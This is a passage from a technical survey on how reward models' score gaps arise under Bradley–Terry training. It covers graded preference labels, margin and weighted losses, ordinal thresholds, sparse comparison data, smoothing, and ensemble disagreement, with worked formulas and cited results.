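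The single score did not use the context labels that PRISM used to train its router. MiCRo, an earlier model with several heads and the same kind of supervision, reached 78.3 and 82.2 percent, so most of the gain on RPR probably comes from knowing which criterion applies. Specifying the criterion keeps disagreement about criteria from shrinking the gap. If one group prefers A for its humour and another prefers B for its caution, the gap can be near +3 or −3 when the prompt specifies the criterion, compared with 0.76 when it doesn't.

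## How strength-of-preference labels change the gap

Many preference datasets record how much better the chosen response was, but the plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores this. A "slightly better" label and a "much better" label contribute the same term, −ln σ(gap). If 80 percent of annotators choose A over B, the optimal gap is 1.39, the log-odds of 80 percent, whether they thought A was slightly or much better. Strength therefore affects the gap only if people choose more consistently when their preference is strong, which raises the agreement rate, or if the developer includes strength in the loss.

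### Whether stronger preferences are more consistent

A simple model of judgement predicts the first route. Suppose each annotator perceives the true gap plus logistic noise, and reports a tie if the perceived gap is less than 0.5 in either direction, "slightly better" from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" from 1.5 to 3 and "much better" above 3. For a pair with a true gap of 1, the labels would divide as follows.

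| Label | Favouring A | Favouring B | A's share of the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 24% | 11% | 70% |
| Better | 26% | 6% | 82% |
| Much better | 12% | 2% | 87% |

The remaining 20 percent are ties. Checking this on real data requires several individual judgements per pair. For each label, one counts how often the pair's other annotators chose the same response, keeping separate totals for "much better" and "slightly better".

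For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected data nearly suited to testing whether annotators agree more when preferences are stronger. Three to five annotators compared each pair of HelpSteer2 responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of personal taste, and call for "much better" when, for example, one answer is correct and the other is not. People should disagree more about taste than about correctness, so the definitions themselves give reason to expect this link.

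However, the processed labels can't confirm it. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, coded from −3 to 3 without a zero, and discarded the pair if these differed by more than two. They then rounded the average and discarded pairs that came out at zero. Three judgements that disagree on direction can pass the first filter only if they are all −1 or 1, and their average then rounds to zero. The judgements kept for each remaining pair therefore agree on direction, whatever their strength, and any disagreement on direction was among those dropped earlier. For example, a pair judged 1, 1, 1, −2 and −3 would enter the training set as "slightly better", with no record of the two people who preferred the other response.

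In the unfiltered data, annotators agreed moderately on direction and strength together, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They favoured the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Most of that imbalance comes from slight preferences, which split 18.5 to 14.8, while stronger ones split 23.1 to 21.7. This would be expected if presentation order sways weak preferences more easily, although stronger language models may simply have written more of the second responses. Strength also correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings, but the same annotators gave both, so this shows that individual annotators were consistent more than it shows that they agreed with each other.

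MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair, offers a less direct test. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on rankings of comparisons, with the strongest preference first. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, of which the first is the stronger, the loss is

−ln[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] − ln[e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)].

With a single comparison, this loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With two comparisons whose gaps are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.72 when the larger gap belongs to the stronger preference and 1.53 when it belongs to the weaker one. The ordinary loss is 0.44 in both cases.

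Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the standard benchmark, by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, averaged over 30 runs. Ranking them by each annotator's stated strength of preference, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). The smaller gain suggests that stated strength doesn't closely track agreement, but the comparison is uneven because agreement pools four people's judgements, while stated strength is one person's report on a two-point scale. Stated strength did beat a random ranking, so it holds some information.

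*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that two improvements can win the same share of choices yet differ greatly in size, and it reports that the Bradley–Terry assumption poorly predicts the strengths labellers state directly. Together with the MultiPref result, this suggests that agreement is at best a rough proxy for strength. A developer who wants score gaps to reflect graded labels has to include the grades in the loss.

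### A margin inside the sigmoid

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) subtracted a constant from the gap before applying the logistic function:

loss = −ln σ(gap − m).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one set of margins m that the Llama 2 team tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The loss subtracts the margin from the gap, so a gap of 4 with a margin of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of 1 with no margin. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart long after the ranking is right.

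To find the new optimum, suppose a share p of annotators chooses A and every label, in either direction, carries the margin m. The expected loss is

L(g) = −p ln σ(g − m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g − m),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

p / (1 + e^(g−m)) = (1 − p) / (1 + e^(−g−m)).

Writing x = e^g and k = e^(−m) and multiplying out turns this into a quadratic, (1 − p)k·x² − (2p − 1)x − pk = 0, whose positive root is

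x = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)k²)] / [2(1 − p)k].

For p = 0.8 and m = 1, k is 0.368 and the square root is 0.668, so x = 1.268 / 0.147 = 8.62. The optimal gap is ln 8.62 = 2.15, up from 1.39 at m = 0. The same formula gives the other targets.

| Agreement rate | No margin | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
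| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 3.11 | 4.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 4.89 | 5.89 |

The margin adds almost its full value to the gap when agreement is high. Near an even split it adds less, but it distorts the level of agreement the gap implies more. When 55 percent of annotators call A much better and 45 percent call B much better, a margin of 3 sets a target gap of 1.55, which would mean 82 percent agreement if read as log-odds. Such a split is plausible, since MultiPref contains pairs with significant preferences on both sides. Gaps from a model trained with margins are no longer log-odds, and no single formula converts them back because the margin varies from label to label.

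### A weight outside the loss

Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength instead:

loss = −w ln σ(gap), with w = 1, 2 or 3.

They describe this as similar to showing the model the stronger pairs more often. If every label on a pair carries the same weight, w multiplies the whole expected loss and the optimum stays at the log-odds. If the votes for A carry an average weight w_A and the votes for B an average weight w_B, the optimum moves to

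g = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(w_A / w_B).

With 80 percent agreement, giving winning votes a weight of 3 and losing votes a weight of 1 raises the target gap from 1.39 to 2.48. Weighting can also reverse the preference. If 60 percent of annotators find A slightly better (weight 1) and 40 percent find B much better (weight 3), the target gap is ln(0.6 / 1.2) = −0.69, so the model should score B higher. With margins of 1 and 3 instead, A would stay ahead by 0.40, almost exactly the unweighted gap. Weights therefore let a minority with strong preferences override a majority with weak ones far more readily than margins of the same size do.

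Most training pairs have a single label, for which neither loss has a finite optimum. The gap then depends on how strongly each loss pushes the scores apart before training ends. The next table gives the size of each loss's gradient on a pair labelled "much better".

| Current gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
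| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The weight acts mainly on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while the margin also keeps widening the gap on pairs that it already ranks correctly. When the gap g is large, σ(−g) is close to e^(−g), so a weight of w widens it about as strongly as a margin of ln w. A weight of 3 is then similar to a margin of 1.1, and a weight of 10 to a margin of 2.3.

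The term "margin" can mislead because it can refer to either the constant inside the sigmoid or the weight outside the logarithm. Wang and colleagues describe their weight as the margin term moved outside the logarithm. With a constant of 10 inside the sigmoid, training would keep widening the gap until it was well above 10, whereas a weight of 10 adds only about 2.3 to the gap.

Whether the labels set margins or weights, the developer chooses the numbers, and the annotations don't determine whether "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better", or ten times. Raising all margins by a common factor widens the gaps, whereas raising all weights by a common factor leaves the optimum unchanged and acts more like a higher learning rate. Two models trained on identical labels can therefore differ in spread because one team used a margin of 3 for a label and the other used 6.

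Another method converts each grade to an assumed agreement rate and uses that rate as a soft label in training. Afsharrad and colleagues give example rates of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The developer sets the gaps almost directly by choosing these rates. If annotators also disagree, the average target includes uncertainty from both the soft labels and the split votes. When 80 percent call A "better" and 20 percent call B "better", with a soft label of 0.85 for each vote, the average target is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71, and the gap is 0.90 instead of the 1.39 that hard labels would give.

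### Plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and weighted losses by RewardBench accuracy, using the same 6,766 training pairs and the same base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained for one epoch, because more epochs caused overfitting, and tried three learning rates for each loss. One set of runs started from the base model and the other from a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

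| Starting point and loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Base model, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Base model, weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness model, plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness model, margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
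| Helpfulness model, weight | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted loss scored highest from both starting points, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. These leads are small given that each score comes from the best of up to four checkpoints, chosen by RewardBench score itself. The margin loss did no better than the plain loss when training started from the base model, and when it started from the helpfulness model, it only matched the 93.0 that model had scored before any preference training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin penalises correct predictions too heavily. For example, at a gap of 1 on a "much better" pair, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They also argue that annotators make more errors on slight preferences, so giving those less weight should protect the model, but they give no figures for this.

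RewardBench accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so we can't tell from the comparison which loss produced the widest gaps. The gradients above suggest that the margin loss did, at least on pairs labelled "much better". Wang and colleagues give a score range only for their final model, which they made by extrapolating the weights of the best weighted-loss model. Its scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to 2.7, but that range includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts.

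### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues replace the chosen constants with learned ones. They use the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for graded answers, which works like the noisy annotator described earlier. Thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into segments, one for each label, and training adjusts the thresholds and the scores together. A label's probability is the probability that the gap plus logistic noise falls into its segment.

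With the thresholds used earlier, the loss for a single "slightly better" label is lowest at a gap of 1, the middle of its segment, and the loss for a single "better" label is lowest at 2.25. Only the loss for "much better" keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas the plain loss does so for all three labels. Graded labels can therefore limit the gaps on weak preferences even when each pair has just one annotator.

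The model also assumes that stronger preferences are more consistent, though the data leave this uncertain. It uses one number, the gap, to determine both how many people choose A and how strongly they say they prefer it. Like the plain Bradley–Terry model, it therefore can't represent strong preferences on both sides. If people split evenly, the gap is zero, and the model predicts mostly mild labels.

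Even with learned thresholds, the scale of the scores depends partly on the developer. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every training pair in its correct segment, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss. In their experiments, thresholds and scores grew throughout training unless they added a penalty on large thresholds. The developer has to choose the strength of that penalty.

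The comparison covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. The version with symmetric thresholds averaged 78.5 percent on RewardBench across these six combinations, against 76.8 for the weighted loss, 75.4 for the margin and 73.8 for graded soft labels. It beat all three alternatives in only three of the six combinations, and each result comes from a single random seed, so the ranking is tentative.

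Llama trained on HelpSteer2 with the plain loss made 433 errors on RewardBench, scoring the wrong response higher by an average of 3.83. The ordinal model made 282 errors, with an average lead of 0.50. The smaller number of errors is a real improvement in ranking, but the 87 percent reduction in their average size is harder to interpret, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing each lead by that model's typical gap would show how much of the reduction is just a difference in scale.

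Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well gaps predict the stated strength of new preferences, using 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. The ordinal model predicted the exact label, out of seven, 29.7 percent of the time and came within one step 72.5 percent of the time. They also fitted thresholds to the margin, weighted and soft-label models after training, and these predicted the exact label only 10.9 to 16.1 percent of the time. This may be partly because they set the thresholds on the training pairs, where the models' gaps were probably larger than on new pairs. But even the ordinal model's exact-label accuracy fell from 60.2 percent on its training pairs to 29.7 percent on new ones, so much of what it had learned about strength was specific to the training pairs.

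### Adaptive margins and rating scales

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the margin from the model itself. It trains reward models for role-playing characters, where expert labels are expensive. The margin is the language-modelling loss on the rejected response minus the loss on the chosen one, so it is large when the model already assigns the chosen response a much higher probability. When the model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, the margin is negative, which weakens the push to separate the two scores. This margin reinforces the model's existing confidence and doesn't measure how strongly any person felt. As written, the formula sums the losses over tokens, so a longer rejected response would also raise the margin unless the code averages them. The reported 13 percent gain over Bradley–Terry in preference ranking is for the whole method, which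 also adds filtered and rewritten training pairs.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to assign each response a probability for every rating on a fixed, ordered scale. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response's rating is higher than the rejected one's. Gaps are differences in rating points, so they can't exceed the length of the scale. An optional second stage uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to confine each response to one region of the scale, then pushes the two responses towards opposite ends of their regions. On a nine-point scale divided into thirds, that would drive a good response and a bad one 8 points apart, a good and a normal one 5 apart, and two good ones 2 apart, so the labels and the layout of the regions would largely determine the gap. The labels made little difference to accuracy, adding 0.3 to 1.0 points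 on the three benchmarks other than RewardBench.

### Whether "much better" means the same thing everywhere

All these methods except ChARM's margin require grades to be comparable across annotators. Suppose one annotator says "much better" on 40 percent of pairs and another on 10 percent. Under a margin loss, the first annotator's pairs get wider gaps even if both people see the responses identically. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this by ranking stated strengths only within each annotator's labels. Converting each annotator's labels to percentiles does something similar. The first annotator's "much better" covers the top 40 percent of that person's preferences and averages the 80th percentile, while the second's averages the 95th.

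The normalisation corrects for a difference in habit if both people judged similar pairs. If the first annotator mostly compared correct code with broken code and the second compared two decent poems, their labels differed because the pairs did, and the normalisation removes that real difference. Pairs that both people judged can help show whether the difference comes from habit or from the pairs themselves, and an ordinal model can use them to estimate separate thresholds for each annotator. Estimating these thresholds requires enough labels from each annotator. MultiPref's roughly 40,000 judgements come from 227 people, or about 180 each, which gives a 10 percent rate of strong labels a standard error of about 2 points. With 20 labels each, the error would be nearly 7 points.

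Learned thresholds can absorb a shift in label use that all annotators share. Afsharrad and colleagues moved between 25 and 100 percent of the training labels by one step, and average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent across these runs, compared with 84.3 percent on the original labels. A single set of thresholds can't correct for annotators who deviate in different directions. Even separate thresholds for each annotator can't distinguish a person who uses "much better" freely from one who has stronger preferences, since both produce the same labels. Normalising gives every annotator the same average intensity, so it also treats the two alike.

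Differences between domains survive normalisation by annotator, because the same person may apply the scale differently to mathematics and to fiction. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines require annotators to use "much better" when one answer is correct and the other incorrect, and "slightly better" when the difference is a matter of taste, so every annotator will give more strong labels on factual prompts than on creative ones. A margin loss then produces wider score gaps on factual prompts, even when annotators agree equally often on both. Normalising within each domain would remove this effect, along with any true difference between the domains in how strongly people prefer one response. We can't tell from the labels alone which of the two was removed, and whether a strong preference marks an important choice is a separate question.

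## How the amount of comparison data in a domain changes the gap

The target gaps so far assume a known agreement rate, but in practice a reward model has to estimate that rate from the votes in the data. In the simplest case, the scores of two responses, A and B, depend only on the votes for that pair. If k of n votes favour A, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(k / (n − k)). When every vote goes to A, n − k is zero and the gap is infinite, whether there was one vote or a hundred.

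Statisticians often prevent this by adding the same number of imaginary votes, or pseudo-votes, to each side. With c pseudo-votes per side, the gap becomes

g = ln((k + c) / (n − k + c)).

| Votes for A and B | No pseudo-votes | 0.1 per side | 1 per side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 2.40 | 0.69 |
| 10 and 0 | infinite | 4.62 | 2.40 |
| 100 and 0 | infinite | 6.91 | 4.62 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
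| 40 and 10 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

When a pair has few votes, the gap can be too wide or too narrow, depending on how strongly training regularises it. With one pseudo-vote per side, a pair at 80 percent agreement gets a gap of 0.92 after 5 votes and 1.32 after 50, both below the true log-odds of 1.39. With a tenth of a pseudo-vote per side, a single vote produces a gap of 2.40, which corresponds to 92 percent agreement. If the true rate is 80 percent, that vote has a one in five chance of going to the less popular response, which would produce an equally wide gap in the wrong direction.

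Without pseudo-votes, the risk of an infinite gap falls fairly quickly as the number of votes grows. If each vote has an 80 percent chance of favouring A, all the votes favour A 33 percent of the time with 5 votes, 11 percent with 10 and 1 percent with 20. But many training pairs have only one vote.

Pseudo-votes add the term c × (−ln σ(g) − ln σ(−g)) to the loss. For small gaps, this term is roughly a constant plus c·g²/4. Penalizing large scores or large weights has a similar effect, and so does stopping training early.

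### Features borrowed from other domains

A neural reward model computes each score from features of the prompt and response, using weights shared across all prompts, rather than storing a separate score for each response. The gap for a pair with a single vote therefore comes mostly from what the model learned on other pairs.

Estimates can still be infinite if the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Separation is easier with more features. Cover's function-counting theorem implies that a scoring layer with d features has an even chance of ranking 2d pairs perfectly when the labels are coin flips. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, that is 4,096 pairs. Training the whole network can separate many more, and the gaps then depend on how long training runs.

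Suppose a reward model uses two features, tidy formatting and a correct reading of a contract. It has learned a weight of 0.8 for formatting from many everyday questions. It can learn the weight for correct reading only from contract-law pairs, in which both answers have the same formatting and every annotator prefers the correct one. With one pseudo-vote added to each side, the gap in favour of the correct answer depends on the number of these pairs.

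| Contract-law pairs in training | Both answers equally tidy | Correct answer untidy, wrong answer tidy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 3.82 |

With no comparison pairs about contract law, the model gives equally tidy answers the same score and scores a tidy wrong answer 0.8 above an untidy correct one. A gap on an everyday question can be the same size, but there it reflects what annotators prefer. In a domain with few comparisons, features learned from other domains may barely separate the responses, giving a narrow spread of scores, or may separate them for the wrong reasons, which can give a spread that looks normal.

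The mix of domains also matters when two domains need different weights on the same feature. Suppose annotators prefer the response with a bulleted list in 70 percent of chat pairs and 30 percent of fiction pairs. A model trained only on chat would give the list a gap of +0.85, and one trained only on fiction would give it −0.85. If a model uses a single weight for both domains and chat supplies 90 percent of the pairs, annotators prefer the list in 66 percent of all pairs, and the model gives it a gap of +0.66 in both domains. An equal mix reduces the gap to zero, and a mix with 10 percent chat gives −0.66. A neural network can learn to weight the list differently depending on the prompt, but it needs enough fiction pairs.

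### Rare comparisons and reward overfitting

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use rare comparisons to explain reward overfitting, in which a reward model's loss on held-out data starts to rise after about one epoch. In their example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The first response is compared with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. It wins that single comparison with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and its estimated score is then infinitely higher than the third's. If it loses, which has probability 0.27, the third response's estimated score is infinitely higher than the first's, and a policy that maximises the estimated score will always produce the third response.

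Bradley–Terry estimates normally converge to the true scores as the data grow, but that guarantee depends on each comparison keeping a fixed share of the data. Zhu and colleagues instead let the rare comparison's share shrink as the dataset grows, so that it still occurs about once on average. They prove that, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a probability of at least 0.09 that the estimated scores' expected loss on new data exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. This probability comes from multiplying the 37 percent chance that the rare comparison occurs exactly once by the 27 percent chance that it goes the wrong way. With ten such responses instead of one, the chance that at least one gets an infinitely high score this way is about 65 percent.

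The paper also analyses why stopping early helps. After one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A pair with votes split 80 to 20 therefore gets a gap twenty times as wide as a pair with votes split 4 to 1, although the preferred response won 80% of the votes in both. Early stopping prevents infinite gaps, but it makes the gap depend on the amount of data.

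Iterative data smoothing changes the labels during training. Each pair starts with a label y of 1 for the recorded choice. After each epoch, the algorithm replaces y with

(1 − β)y + β·σ(g),

where g is the model's current gap in favour of that choice, and trains the next epoch on the new labels. Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.7 for their language reward models. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 60 percent after the first epoch, the new label is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, which lowers the target gap from infinity to 0.94. If it already gives 90 percent, the label becomes 0.93 and the target gap 2.59.

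The method is meant to let pairs with many comparisons reach a suitable gap before their labels move far towards one half. For rare pairs, the labels move towards one half before the scores have changed much, so the gap stays small. However, Zhu and colleagues prove that the process has only one stationary point, where the gap is zero and the label is one half, so training to that point would erase the gaps on well-covered pairs too. Their accuracy guarantee applies only at an intermediate stage, when the scores of a well-covered pair have settled but its labels have barely changed. It doesn't cover the language-model experiments, because with β = 0.7 labels can change a lot in a single epoch.

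In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, plain training overfitted, while with smoothed training the loss on new data fell and then levelled off. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of rarely compared responses didn't prevent overfitting, possibly because a finite penalty cannot correct an unbounded score. Each setting used a single random seed.

Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They replaced the human choices with choices simulated from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. Without smoothing, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with smoothing continued to fall. A policy trained against the unsmoothed reward model began to lose ground-truth reward within a few thousand steps,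 while a policy trained against the smoothed one kept gaining it. These results don't show whether smoothing narrowed the gaps on rare kinds of pair, as the theory predicts, or reduced overconfidence everywhere.

### Large gaps that predict a tie

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) addresses scarce data by changing the curve that converts score gaps into probabilities. The method first fits the scores using the logistic function. It then fits a new curve to the observed win rates, requiring only that a larger gap never lowers the predicted probability. It can repeat both steps. Where win rates don't rise with the gap, the fitted curve is flat. Around zero, the curve can stay at 50 percent over a range of gaps, so the model can predict a tie between two items whose scores differ.

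Yamasaki simulated tournaments of 25 to 400 players with 1, 5 or 25 matches per pair, and drew the results from a non-logistic curve. The isotonic model's advantage over plain Bradley–Terry was clearest when data were either scarce or plentiful. With scarce data, the plain model overfitted and could produce very large score differences. With plentiful data, the isotonic model did better because it corrected the shape of the curve. On football and baseball results, it predicted better only when a small share of the pairs was available for training. It predicted better over a wider range on tennis results, where only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairs had met. Too many repetitions caused overfitting, so Yamasaki also tested using cross-validation to choose the number of repetitions.

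The experiments did not include language reward models, but they show that a wide gap from scarce data can be useless for predicting who will win. The method would have a further problem with a reward model whose data covers domains unevenly, because it fits one curve to all pairs. A gap of 3 would get the same predicted probability in a domain with little comparison data as in one with plenty, even if it were reliable only in the second. Correcting this would require a separate curve for each domain and enough labels to fit each one.

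### How many comparisons a regression needs

Fitting a separate score to each response gives finite estimates only if the comparisons link all the responses. This means that however the responses are split into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. Ordinary preference data fail this condition because they never compare responses across prompts and usually record only one winner per pair.

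*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the preference data used to train reward models with a public leaderboard that ranks 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but preference data with N responses typically contain only N/2. A reward model therefore has to work as a regression that predicts each score from an embedding, the vector that represents the prompt and response inside a language model.

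Sun, Shen and Ton prove that the gaps from such a regression converge to the true ones over most of the embedding space. The proof assumes that the true score varies smoothly with the embedding, that the network has a suitable size and fits the data nearly as well as possible, and that the data rarely compare very unequal responses. Apart from logarithmic factors and one that varies little, their bound on the error in a gap shrinks in proportion to

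n^(−m / (2(m + d))) / (p(1 − p)),

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of embedding dimensions, m the smoothness of the true score and p a probability between the true and predicted preference. This is the version with the weakest assumption about unequal pairs.

The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4 at 50 percent agreement and 21 at 95 percent, so here too the widest gaps are the least certain.

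The bound shrinks very slowly with more data. With a smoothness of 2 and ten dimensions, ten times as many comparisons would reduce it by 17 percent. With 2,048 dimensions, the reduction would be 0.1 percent, which the logarithmic factors would outweigh. Real reward models presumably do better because only a few directions in the embedding matter for preferences. The theorem also concerns average error over the training comparisons, so a domain that supplies 1 percent of them could have errors many times larger than the average without changing the average much.

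### Informative pairs and comparisons across prompts

Coverage depends on which responses annotators compare as well as how many pairs they label. Sun, Shen and Ton tested this using reward models to simulate annotators. For each prompt, they ranked ten responses by true score and trained on either the middle two or the best and worst. When they used the middle two, ordinary same-prompt training often produced a reward model that could not pick better responses. Randomly chosen pairs had true-score gaps nearly as small as those of the middle pairs, so a domain can have many labelled pairs and still provide little information.

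Sun, Shen and Ton propose comparing responses to different prompts, which the Bradley–Terry formula allows. Suppose the true scores of responses to each prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The gap between two random responses to the same prompt then has a variance of 2, and an annotator who follows the formula picks the better one 72.5 percent of the time. If the prompts' average scores also have a variance of 1, the gap between responses to different prompts has a variance of 4, and the share of correct choices rises to 77.8 percent. Their example pairs these percentages with score variances of 2 and 4, apparently because it omits the doubling that comes from subtracting two scores.

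Part of this improvement might come only from learning that some prompts get better responses than others, which doesn't affect the gap between two responses to the same prompt. But the experiments suggest that comparisons across prompts also help the model rank responses to the same prompt. With 40,000 simulated annotations, reward models trained across prompts generally chose better from 500 responses to one prompt than models trained within prompts. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar. Comparisons across prompts also fix the offsets between prompts, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. Human annotators may find it much harder than simulated ones to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation, and the experiments didn't test this.

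Sun, Shen and Ton also varied the number of annotations from 5,000 to 40,000. They measured the quality of the chosen responses, which depends only on how the responses rank, so the results don't show whether the score gaps widened or narrowed.

Razin and colleagues' main experiment, described earlier, measured spread while changing the training data. Normalised variance doubled when the policy's own pairs replaced the UltraFeedback pairs, which fits the idea that training on similar responses teaches the reward model the features that separate them. But the two sets of pairs differed in more than coverage, and offsets between prompts may have contributed to the increase. To isolate the effect of a domain's share of the data, an experiment would need to change only that share, for instance by subsampling the domain's pairs, and measure the spread again.

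### Disagreement between reward models trained on the same data

If the training data determine a gap well, reward models trained on them from different random starting points should give nearly the same gap. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes, using every combination of five pretraining seeds and five reward-training seeds. Within each set, the models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution. On a summarisation task, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

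The reward models agreed much less when choosing among sampled responses. On both summarisation and helpfulness, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, at every model size. This figure doesn't measure how far the gaps differed, because tiny differences can change the choice if the top few responses have almost equal scores. But the models' rankings of whole sets of responses also diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the pretraining seeds differed.

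Disagreement between models can help identify unreliable predictions. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five models on separate sets of prompts and measured how much their predicted preference probabilities varied from model to model on new comparisons. The average of the five predictions picked the right response 92.0 percent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least variance, and 59.4 percent of the time in the tenth with the most. Variance was only moderately useful for detecting individual errors, with an AUROC of 0.670. Some of the relationship between variance and accuracy would exist anyway, because probabilities that are all close to 0 or 1 can't vary much and usually belong to easy pairs.

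Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much ten scoring layers disagreed about the gaps. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on about 50,000 pairs from eight public datasets, attached nine more scoring layers, then froze the rest of the network and trained all ten layers on the same data. The next table gives the typical standard deviation of the gap across the ten layers on RewardBench pairs (the square root of the median variance), with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. The last column gives the ensemble's accuracy.

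| RewardBench category | Chosen response's score | Gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 1.95 | 1.17 | 95.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 2.13 | 0.49 | 44.5% |
| Safety | 2.27 | 0.92 | 55.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.11 | 0.10 | 81.8% |

Scores varied across layers much more than gaps did, so most of the variation consisted of offsets that moved both responses' scores together. This is likely because features common to both responses cancel out of the gap, so training barely changes their weights from each layer's random starting values.

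This matters when developers use disagreement in scores as a warning. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) penalised a GPT-2 policy more heavily for moving towards responses on which the ten scores varied more. Of 80 policies trained this way, about 5 percent were worse than the starting model, compared with 29 percent of those trained without the adjustment. The adjustment helped even though much of the variance it used probably came from offsets, which carry no information about which response is better.

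Low disagreement about the gaps doesn't establish good coverage. If the ten layers differed mainly in scale, say by 20 percent, a gap of 5 would vary by 1 and a gap of 0.5 by only 0.1. The standard deviation for Reasoning may therefore be low because the gaps there were small, and dividing each standard deviation by the average gap would help test this. The layers also disagreed less on Chat-Hard than on Chat, yet the ensemble ranked more than half the Chat-Hard pairs wrongly. The ten layers shared all their features, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more robust than those that shared one, but policies could still exploit errors that all the members made, such as giving high scores to long replies that didn't answer the question.

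## How training inflates or compresses the gaps

The target for each gap depends on annotators' choices and the amount of data, but a trained reward model's gap may be smaller or larger than that target. A pair with one recorded choice has no finite target, so a model that already ranks the pair correctly can still lower its loss by widening the gap. The loss falls from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6.

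The pressure to widen a gap falls quickly as the gap grows. The derivative of the loss has size σ(−g), the probability that the model still gives to the rejected response. Suppose training could adjust one pair's gap directly, starting from zero and moving in very small steps. The gap would grow at a rate of 1/(1 + e^g), and solving this equation gives

t = g + e^g − 1,

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

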